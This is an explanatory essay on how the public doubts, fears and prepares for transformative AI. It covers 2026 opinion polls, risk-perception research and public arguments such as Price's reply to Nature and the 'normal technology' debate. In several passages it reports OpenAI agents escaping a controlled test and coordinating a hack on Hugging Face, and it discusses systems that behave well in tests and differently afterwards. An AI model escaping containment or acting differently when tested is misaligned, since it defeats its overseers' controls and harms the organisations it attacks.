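# Public scepticism and public preparedness about transformative AI

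## What counts as scepticism and what counts as preparedness

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers disagree about how near it is and how dangerous it would be, and pollsters now ask the public versions of both questions. The answers are easy to misread. In October 2026, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, yet 50 per cent said that it was good for them personally, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). People can also believe that AI does harm without worrying about it, putting it ahead of other problems or doing something about it, so a majority for one of these does not imply a majority for another.

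### Three attitudes that share a name

People who say claims about transformative AI are exaggerated can mean different things. One is capability scepticism, which is doubt that AI will become very powerful, or that it will do so soon. For example, an accountant named Ruth might ask a chatbot about tax law, catch it making up a rule and conclude that such systems will remain fallible assistants for decades. She would have no view on whether superhuman machines would be safe, because she doesn't expect any. Her position is a forecast that events could confirm or refute.

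Risk scepticism is doubt that powerful AI would cause grave harm. Daniel, an engineer who is also imaginary, thinks AI will outdo people at most office work within ten years, and he looks forward to it. Early aircraft killed many of their pilots, but engineers removed the faults one by one, and he sees no reason why AI should go differently. The obvious reply is that people can fix a fault only if the failure leaves someone able to fix it. Arguments with people like Daniel therefore often turn to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Daniel can accept the reply in principle and still ask why anyone should expect such a large failure before many smaller ones. A sceptic can also doubt one harm and not another. In the poll that ABC News reported, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 33 per cent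 saw a high risk of human extinction.

Distrust of the industry is doubt that AI firms are honest or careful. Marta, a fictional union organiser, thinks that AI is mostly hype and that executives talk about superhuman machines to impress investors. She still wants strict regulation, because employers already use AI to screen applicants and monitor staff, and a system that works badly can do a lot of damage in those roles. Her neighbour distrusts the same firms because he suspects them of hiding how powerful their systems have become. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent of Americans worry that AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, and both Marta and her neighbour would be in that group.

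Marta's combination of views is probably common. In a Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026, 76 per cent of respondents were sceptical of AI's accuracy and 74 per cent said the government was not doing enough to regulate it, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. If both questions went to the whole sample, at least half of the respondents must have given both answers, since the shares add up to 150 per cent. Doubt about the accuracy of today's systems is only a rough proxy for capability scepticism, because a person can distrust a chatbot's answers and still expect later systems to be very powerful. Even so, it would be unsafe to infer that someone who supports regulation believes in very powerful AI.

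None of these attitudes is by definition a mistake. Inventors and investors have promised many revolutions that never came, and Ruth may have that record in mind.

### How fast AI has moved

Whether Ruth underestimates AI depends on what AI has done since she last looked. In November 2022 OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT, which answered typed questions in fluent prose but regularly got long multiplication wrong. In July 2025 Google DeepMind announced that a version of its Gemini model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. By September 2026, The Straits Times reported, AI was upending the work of computer programmers, and OpenAI had disclosed that its agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another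 company's systems. All of this took less than four years, and a slight majority of Americans say the pace is faster than they expected, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The effect on employment as a whole is much less clear. People underestimate AI if they expected a particular achievement later than it came, or if they judge current systems by their experience of old ones. Those who doubt that AI will cause mass unemployment or extinction may turn out to be wrong, but events have not settled either question.

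### From belief to action

Belief here means what a person expects to happen, and people's answers depend heavily on whom the question is about. In an October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6 per cent of Americans considered AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7 per cent considered it so for the average American. The gap was wider in a Quinnipiac poll reported by HotHardware, in which 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 69 per cent of those in work were not especially worried about their own. The two answers are compatible, because if AI removed one job in ten, nine workers in ten would have been right not to worry about theirs, though some of the gap may still be wishful thinking.

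Concern is how worried a person says they are when asked about something, whether or not they would have thought of it themselves. For example, Chapman University runs a yearly survey in which people rate their fear of things that the researchers name. In 2026, AI "harming the political process" came third, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026).

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody has prompted them. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The category "Advancement of computers/technology" did not rise above 1 per cent in any of the seven readings listed in July 2026, although people could name more than one problem. That figure may somewhat understate AI's salience, because a respondent who fears losing a job to AI might say "unemployment". Even so, far more people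 express concern about AI when asked about it than name it unprompted. According to NDTV's *Trump, Iran, Economy*, half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but in Pew's open question about voters' worries the runner-up to the economy was government ethics, at 9 per cent, so AI cannot have scored higher than that.

Many questions about "importance" fall between concern and salience. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports that just before the November 2026 midterms, 42 per cent of registered voters called limits on building data centres, which house the computers that run AI, very important or the most important issue. The pollster had named the issue, so the figure does not show how many voters would have raised it unprompted. Data centres are also a poor proxy for transformative AI, since people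 object to their noise as well as to the technology.

Action is the hardest step, and a worried person may have good reason not to take it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), can picture self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night, and he fears for his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. Research on health warnings suggests that this feeling commonly keeps people from acting. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when people also believed they could do something effective, and that fear without this belief tended to produce denial and avoidance.

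The order of belief, concern, salience and action is a simplification, and people often skip steps. A family that saves money for reasons unrelated to AI may be better protected than one that talks about AI constantly.

### What would count as preparedness

Preparedness means steps individuals, firms or governments take in advance that would reduce harm if transformative AI arrived. Opinions about AI don't count, however strong. Adopting AI doesn't count by itself either, because a company that buys AI tools to cut costs may become more exposed to failures of those tools.

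For a household, preparedness could mean savings that cover several months without a wage, or a qualification in work that machines are slower to take over. It could be as small as an agreement among relatives to ring back on a known number before sending money, since software can now imitate a voice. An ordinary firm prepares by keeping staff who can do the work without the AI system and having them practise, or by fixing its computer security before AI-assisted attacks become routine. More is at stake in the firms that build AI, where preparedness would include tests before release, computers that an AI system cannot escape during testing, and a rule, set in advance, for when to stop. A government would need inspectors who understand the technology and have the legal right to examine it, a requirement that firms report accidents, unemployment benefits that it can expand quickly, and an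 emergency plan that officials have rehearsed.

Some cases are hard to classify. ABC News reported that after meeting technology executives in September 2026, President Trump said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Such a promise counts as preparedness only to the extent that it leads the firms to do things they would not have done anyway. Residents who block a data centre have acted, and they may slow AI development a little, but the delay does not add to a worker's savings, and people who agree about the dangers of AI disagree about whether delay reduces them.

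Preparedness also doesn't require belief that transformative AI is likely. People insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. If a precaution costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L*, it pays on average whenever the probability of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*. A hypothetical precaution that costs $500 and would avert a loss of $20,000 is therefore worth taking at any probability above 2.5 per cent. Ruth might put the chance of losing her job to AI within five years at 5 per cent and an alarmed colleague might put it at 60 per cent, but such a precaution against that loss would be worth taking on either estimate. Their disagreement matters for precautions that are expensive or might not work, as is the case with many of the large ones.

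### Dread, amplification and the deficit model

Much of the research on attitudes to AI borrows from older work on nuclear power and chemicals. From the 1970s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues developed what became known as the psychometric account of risk perception. They asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on scales such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and whether science understands it. The ratings fell into two clusters. One, which Slovic called dread, covered hazards that seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they hit. The other covered hazards that seemed new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Slovic (1987) reported in *Perception of Risk* that lay people judged a hazard riskier, and wanted it regulated more strictly,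 mainly when it scored high on dread, while experts' ratings followed expected deaths per year. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

When Slovic and his colleagues asked lay people to estimate yearly deaths, the estimates roughly matched the statistics, so he concluded that people meant more by "risk" than a death toll. Applied to AI, this account suggests that the word covers at least two hazards. A superhuman system that nobody can switch off would rank high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and a homework helper on a phone would rank low on both, so a respondent's worry would depend a good deal on which one they pictured. Chapman's survey found that frequent users of AI worry about it less, which fits the account, although the Marketplace correspondent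 could not tell from the data whether using AI calms people or calm people use it more. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised a more general objection in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000). He argued that the impressive correlations came from averaging over many people, and that dread and novelty explain much less of why one person worries more than another.

The psychometric account also leaves out how hazards come to people's attention. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) noted that most people learn of most dangers second-hand. News of an accident passes through what they called stations, such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends, and each station strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others. The public's response can then lead to boycotts, lawsuits, new laws and lost trust, which can cost more than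 the accident did. Investigators detected no deaths from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, but it changed the American nuclear industry for decades. The same process can also reduce concern, so that familiar deadly hazards such as radon gas in homes get little attention.

OpenAI's escaped agents are an example, because hardly anyone outside two companies experienced the event directly. In the weeks that followed, a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned out of fear that AI could wipe out humanity, which amplified the alarm, while Trump called such warnings a "hoax". The framework is useful for tracing how public reactions to an event like this develop. It is much less useful for deciding whether the public ended up too worried or not worried enough, because "amplification" implies a correct initial level of concern, which nobody has measured for transformative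 AI.

A simpler explanation of public doubt, which its critics named the deficit model, is that people disagree with experts because they lack knowledge, so the remedy is to supply it. Sociologists of science rejected this model largely because of cases like the one in Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992). After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Government scientists expected the contamination of sheep to pass within weeks. They had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, but in the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. The government had announced restrictions for three weeks, but they lasted for years. The scientists also gave grazing advice that no hill farmer could follow, and did not ask the farmers what they knew. The farmers' distrust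 was a reasonable response to that experience, and teaching them about radioactivity would not have removed it.

Survey statistics also count against the deficit model. Allum and colleagues (2008), in *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures*, pooled nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were only slightly more favourable to it. The model still appears on both sides of debates about AI. Some enthusiasts assume that people would welcome AI if they understood it, and some who fear extinction assume that people would be terrified. Both assumptions need evidence. Knowledge still matters, though. Ruth may have sound reasons to distrust AI firms and still be two years out of date on what their products can do.

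### What different kinds of evidence can establish

No single method shows both what people believe and how they act on it. Speeches and newspaper columns show which arguments are circulating, but not how many people accept them. A poll measures the share of respondents who chose a given answer to one wording on one date. Repeating the poll with the same wording shows how answers change, but not why. Surveys of AI researchers record what specialists expect, but specialists have misjudged their own field before, so finding out who underestimated AI requires comparing dated forecasts with what happened.

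Researchers need experiments to establish what causes people's views about AI. In the laboratory, psychologists can isolate a habit of mind, such as the tendency to underestimate exponential growth, but they need a further argument to show that the same habit governs what people think about AI. In survey experiments, researchers give different texts to randomly chosen groups, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. They usually measure those answers within minutes, so it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

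Evidence of action has to come from records of what people, firms and governments did, such as savings, training, company rules, budgets and laws. It is hard to infer motives from these records. Earlier warnings about technology are useful because their outcomes are known. But when preparation prevented the harm, the warning looks exaggerated afterwards. This is known as the preparedness paradox, and a historian who counts every such case as a false alarm will find far too many false alarms.

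## How AI is dismissed and dramatised in public argument

Many of the current arguments about transformative AI took shape in 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May, more than 100 AI professors and several industry leaders signed a short statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics responded within weeks. Most of the slogans on either side rest on premises that readers can examine, and some of the arguments are much better than the slogans.

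### Science fiction and false alarms

People can quickly dismiss a warning about AI by calling it science fiction. When the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about the dangers of AI in 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, cautioned readers against "sci-fi" presented as science. Critics who make this argument assume that the danger comes from stories and has no evidence behind it. Few people would demand attention for a danger without any evidence, so the dispute is about whether such evidence exists.

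Novelists imagined trips to the Moon long before anyone made one, so an idea's appearance in fiction is little evidence for or against it. Serious versions of the scenario don't require an army of robots. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people, that would act through any device it could reach, such as laboratory equipment. One part of the scenario has already happened. As Gulf News' *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* recounts, the OpenAI agents that escaped from their test coordinated their attack on Hugging Face, a site that stores code. This is evidence that AI agents can escape a test and work together, but not that they could defeat every human attempt to stop them.

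Another quick dismissal is that people have heard such predictions before. In September 2026, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said "we've all seen this movie before", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. In his telling, somebody announces a catastrophe, the media get excited, and everyone hears that they will be dead in ten years.

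AI researchers have supplied some of the material for this argument. Early enthusiasts made grand promises that soon failed, and after a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, Britain's research council sharply cut its funding of the field. These were failed promises rather than failed warnings, but they are a good reason to distrust confident dates, including confident claims that powerful AI is a century away, since forecasters have erred in both directions. The fact that humanity is still here is also weak evidence about new dangers, because nobody would be left to look back on an extinction warning that came true.

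### *Nature*'s editorial and the low bar

A more considered objection, which the journal *Nature* made in a June 2023 editorial, is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already does. The editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". They compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand, and said the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Ethicists made the same complaint about industry leaders who dominate the discussion, in a paper that the University of Washington publicised under the title *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*.

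The argument depends on three claims: that the present harms are real, that public attention is scarce, and that talk of extinction takes attention away from those harms. Hardly anyone disputes that AI already does some harm. Researchers have since tested the claim about attention in experiments. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* describes an earlier *Nature* editorial that took a different position, defending the "legitimate concerns" of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking after a think tank had given them a mocking "Luddite award".

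The philosopher Huw Price answered the 2023 editorial within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) and at more length in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He starts from a rule that safety engineers already follow: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show that the burden of proof depends on how bad a mistake would be. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who was would be far worse. Criminal courts demand strong proof before they convict, because they treat convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one.

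Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that the seals could fail in the cold. NASA officials reacted with disdain, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing all seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed engineers, who thought the risk was closer to one in 100.

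Price proposes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. He thinks the limit should be this low because about eight billion people are alive, so even a one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone amounts, on average, to 800 deaths, more than a hundred times as many as in the *Challenger* disaster. *Nature*'s editors would have had to be confident that the risk was below this limit to set it aside. Price doubts that they had the expertise to judge this, given that scientists as prominent as Stuart Russell of Berkeley were worried. He takes no position on whether catastrophe is likely.

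He also rejects the choice between present and future harms. The same regulators will have to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit what people can do later. Brauner and Chan, two young AI researchers, similarly argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on today's problems could help prevent the extreme ones.

Price's rule can be abused, though. Suppose a stranger in the street threatens to kill 10<sup>30</sup> people by magic unless you give him your wallet. You put the chance that he can do it at one in 10<sup>20</sup>. The expected loss is still 10<sup>10</sup> lives, more than the Earth's population, and if you lower your estimate he can simply name a larger number. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. If it can't be solved, anyone with a sufficiently frightening story is entitled to everyone's attention. Price calls the objection reasonable. He answers that in practice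 people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

That answer deals with the stranger, but it is less secure for AI, because those probabilities are judgements not based on counted cases. Many sceptics dispute whether such judgements deserve trust. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that the difference is one of degree. But the degree matters, because the engineers had designed the system that failed, whereas nobody has yet built a superintelligence. The aviation figure is also hard to apply, since it is a rate per flight and AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. One chance in 10 million for each new model would be a very different standard from one chance in 10 million for the whole century.

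A risk can also deserve attention without justifying every precaution against it. A small probability can justify paying a research team, but a worldwide halt to AI development could lead to deaths if AI would have produced new medicines. When a precaution can do great harm, a false alarm is no longer a minor mistake, and the asymmetry in Price's argument shrinks. I think his reply succeeds against the demand that people stop discussing extinction, but it doesn't settle how much anyone should spend on preventing it.

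### An ordinary technology

In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a much more developed case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Their central claim is that AI changes society only after a long series of steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Research can move very fast while the later steps take decades.

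Most of their examples concern those later steps. A widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Electric power brought factories little extra productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Forty per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

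The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence much sooner, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital having adopted it, and a survey in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures show that a chatbot needs far less installation than a dynamo, but they count anyone who uses AI at all, so they don't answer the point about how little of the working day it filled.

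The deeper disagreement is about self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years AI will be good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and AI laboratories can use it without waiting for hospitals or courts. In a September 2025 follow-up essay in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better design can't remove obstacles outside the AI system, such as the time patients in a drug trial take to recover. The AI Futures Project treats at least some of these limits as temporary. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently as a teenager would need much less experience. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many of the obstacles are failures of learning, which more capable systems could overcome, and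 how many are laws, habits and physical delays.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard themselves as sceptics, and they don't fit neatly into the categories used here. The industrial revolution also took decades, so they could expect AI to be transformative but gradual. They are closer to risk scepticism, since they think that keeping control of AI is not especially hard. Many readers nevertheless took the title of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, to mean that AI had stopped improving. Interest in the essay surged in August 2025 after OpenAI's model GPT-5 disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since their argument doesn't depend on whether capabilities stall. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, praised the label partly because people would misinterpret it constructively. In *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critic wrote that the essay was popular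 mainly because people, the critic included, would like it to be true. That may well be why some readers liked it, but it doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

### Extinction, godlike machines, lost jobs and China

The usual argument for extinction is that a superintelligence could kill us without malice if it had far more power than we have and goals even slightly different from ours. The Bulletin article compares humanity to an ant colony on a building site, where the builders have nothing against the ants but kill them by building. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike the ants, design the system, can test it before releasing it and control its electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such external limits can keep AI under control even if its goals never match ours perfectly. Someone who fears extinction has to explain why the limits would fail, for example because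 a system behaved well in tests and differently afterwards.

Hopeful stories about AI describe a godlike machine that cures every disease, while frightening ones describe a godlike machine that nobody can resist. Both assume that enough intelligence brings almost unlimited power. Narayanan and Kapoor object that there is no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could rank far above us, and that the power to change the world is what matters. They made the testable predictions that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

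The AI Futures Project points out that size, like intelligence, has no single scale. A long thin snake is bigger than a person in one sense and smaller in another, yet a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than a person. This is a fair defence of the word "superintelligence", but it doesn't show that a very intelligent system could do everything, because some knowledge comes only from experiments that take time.

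Arguments against the image of AI as a godlike machine can date quickly. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, described AI as one more step in the growing role of mathematics and data. It credited recent discoveries "by AI" to scientists who had cleverly restated problems in a form that machines could handle. This was a useful correction at the time, but it is harder to apply to a system that reaches gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, where examiners set the problems for people rather than machines.

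Predictions of a collapse in jobs assume that AI will soon do most paid tasks more cheaply than people, that employers will adopt it quickly, and that it will also take the new work that people might move into. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute how fast this will happen. They add that when a machine takes over a task, the price of that task falls and people turn to things that machines can't yet do. That reply holds only while such things exist, so a machine that learned new tasks as fast as people would undermine it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the prediction that all employment will suddenly collapse, but they accept that particular occupations can suffer severe job losses, as copywriters and translators already had by 2025.

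Politicians use the race with China to make AI seem momentous and its dangers seem secondary. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States could not afford to lose to China. A day earlier China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition", according to Gulf News. Officials in each country can therefore quote the other as proof of a race. The argument is that AI will give its owner a decisive advantage, that an American slowdown would hand this advantage to China, and that this would be worse than the risks of going fast. The argument is strongest for ordinary dangers, such as a rival with better hacking tools. But if a very powerful system would escape the control of whoever built it, coming first would not protect the winner.

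### Whom doubt and alarm serve

In 2018 Seth Baum, an American researcher on catastrophic risks, examined how doubt about superintelligence could become a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which is meant to improve understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has another purpose, such as preventing regulation. His model was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that the science on smoking and cancer was still unresolved. Cigarette companies could then argue that governments should hold off, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe. Other industries and opponents of regulation later did the same with acid rain, global warming and industrial chemicals.

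Baum thought that AI might suit this strategy even better. Many of the leading experts build the technology themselves, as if the research on tobacco and cancer had been done by crop scientists working for the farmers who grew it. Some AI firms also run the search engines and social networks where people get their information. And experiments cannot easily resolve doubts about superintelligence, whereas climate projections rest partly on physics that anyone can demonstrate in a laboratory.

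In 2018, Baum found only hints of politicised scepticism. Sceptics ran no advertising campaigns and mostly did not attack scholars who worried about AI's risks. Only two of 45 projects trying to build general-purpose AI dismissed concerns about those risks. The hints came from academics who feared that exaggerated claims would bring another collapse in funding, and from executives such as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who had commercial reasons to make computers seem harmless.

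The comparison with tobacco is limited because tobacco companies cast doubt on a link with cancer that doctors had established, whereas researchers have reached no consensus on superintelligence. A person who doubts that superintelligence is near may be right, and Baum takes no side on that. He also saw that firms might instead express concern to look responsible and escape regulation, as polluting companies do when they advertise their care for the environment.

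Many people now make that opposite charge, saying that a frightening product sounds powerful, which impresses investors, and that talk of distant disasters distracts regulators from what firms do today. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticises governments for now putting much of their energy into speculative future systems, and gives Britain's AI Security Institute as an example. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy circles often treat talk of human-level AI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while the firms' own scientists and engineers pursue it in earnest.

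The cruder version of the charge, that AI firms invented the fear, does not fit the history. In 1965, long before the present firms existed, the statistician I. J. Good described machines that design ever better machines. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) traces the modern worry to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and notes that Silicon Valley took it up later. The firms may still have found the fear useful.

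*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) questions the sincerity of the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement. If they thought their current systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed control to governments. They did not, which suggests that few of them expected extinction soon. But someone can think a danger is ten years away and still think preparations should begin now. An executive may also believe that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful rivals, although that belief also serves the executive's interests.

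### September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him. Salon's *"Hoax": Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) connects their appeals with recent reports of AI agents carrying out large hacking operations on their own. Former scientists and other staff of the companies had also given warnings. Two days later Trump replied in six social media posts. He called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", likened it to global warming and the investigation of his links with Russia, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he also alleged that a conspiracy was behind efforts to limit the technology.

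Baum had worried that companies would spread doubt to protect their profits. In this case, the heads of three leading companies raised the alarm, and an elected politician who opposed regulation spread the doubt, with climate change as his comparison. Trump also asked why AI firms wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", which is an awkward question for anyone who thinks the warnings are marketing. But Truthout reports that the companies advocated self-regulation, which would cost them much less than government oversight. Slower development can also benefit a company that is already ahead.

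Johnson's explanation of "hoax" was narrower than Trump's posts. He said Trump meant that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years", and many people who worry about AI would agree. Someone who puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 2 per cent could accept Johnson's sentence as a forecast and still regard AI as the most dangerous technology.

The episode also produced unlikely alliances. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, planned a joint event in favour of keeping AI under human control. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said that nobody could trust the "self-interested billionaires" who run AI companies, but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She called for strict regulation.

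### What studies of texts can show

Researchers use content analysis to measure how common each of these arguments is, since a few prominent quotations can't show this. They sort a defined set of texts into categories by stated rules. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, applied a version of this method to all eight foresight reports that the World Health Organization published between 2021 and early 2024. He marked each explicit reference to AI and classed it as "strong" if it presented AI as human-like, superintelligent or a force transforming the world, and as "weak" if it described a particular use in a particular setting. Strong narratives were rare and appeared in introductions, where they helped to explain why the exercise was urgent, while the main text dealt with problems such as poor data, bias and missing infrastructure.

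So officials in at least one health agency can discuss AI at length while barely mentioning extinction. But six of the eight reports date from 2022 or earlier, before the public argument of 2023, and policy papers differ from newspapers. Tucker's "strong" category combines great power with great danger, so it doesn't distinguish doubt about AI's capabilities from doubt about its risks.

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, from fields that included computing, literature and education, and asked them which stories about AI were dominant. The scholars described hopeful stories that were too optimistic or gave AI magical powers, and fearful ones in which AI surpassed humanity or threatened a person's livelihood and safety. They thought this polarisation misled the public, and they blamed the media, science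 fiction writers and large technology firms. Chubb and her colleagues say they recorded what experts believed about the stories and did not count the stories. They also cite research that found news coverage of AI ethics was growing but shallow, and other work on the "scary robots" of the mainstream media.

Even a perfect count of headlines would not show what readers believe. Readers might skip articles about AI causing extinction, laugh at them or find them convincing, and editors might have chosen them because readers were already worried. A keyword search would even count Trump's posts about robots marching into cities as extinction stories, although he wrote them to ridicule the idea. To connect coverage with belief, researchers would have to track what particular people read and question them before and afterwards, or run survey experiments.

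## What non-experts say in opinion polls

At least six national polls in the United States included questions about AI between 13 September and 18 October 2026. Most respondents were worried, but the size of the majority and the view it held depended a good deal on the question.

### What worries Americans

The poll in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society is among the more reliable ones, because the research firm Ipsos drew its 2,545 adults from a panel that it recruits at random. Many other online polls rely on people who sign up to answer surveys for small rewards. Ipsos ran the poll for ABC News and The Washington Post from 9 to 13 October.

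ABC News reports that 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65 per cent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The figure was 62 per cent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54 per cent for greater economic inequality, and 33 per cent for human extinction, the lowest of the risks. Only 34 per cent saw a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier, and only 13 per cent saw a big chance of it creating many new jobs.

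This order shows which outcomes people think are most likely, but those may not be the ones they would mind most. Someone who thinks more hacking is nearly certain and gives extinction a one-in-twenty chance could still fear extinction more.

NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults for the Associated Press from 24 to 28 September. According to Boston 25 News, 64 per cent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent said "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

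YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS from 16 to 18 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents preferred to slow it down, although most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These wishes conflict unless China also slows down or the United States has a large enough lead to give some of it up.

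### Hope and nervousness in other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, 59 per cent said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks and 52 per cent said that such products made them nervous. These shares total 111 per cent, so at least about 11 per cent of respondents must have said both.

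In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80 per cent of respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and more were excited than nervous. People can therefore expect AI to change a great deal without being afraid of it. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found a similar divide at work. Over 80 per cent of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI in their jobs, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. The survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general, so it probably overstates the contrast.

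Some of Americans' pessimism about AI may be about the government more than the technology. Stanford HAI reports that only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 per cent, and Singapore's share was 81 per cent. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May 2026 YouGov poll in which two thirds of Americans said government policy certainly or probably would not make sure that people use AI appropriately.

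### Worse for society than for oneself

In the ABC poll, 50 per cent said AI was good for them personally, but only 42 per cent said it was good for society. This eight-point difference is too large to be sampling error, because its margin of error would be only about four points even if Ipsos had asked each half of its sample just one of the two questions.

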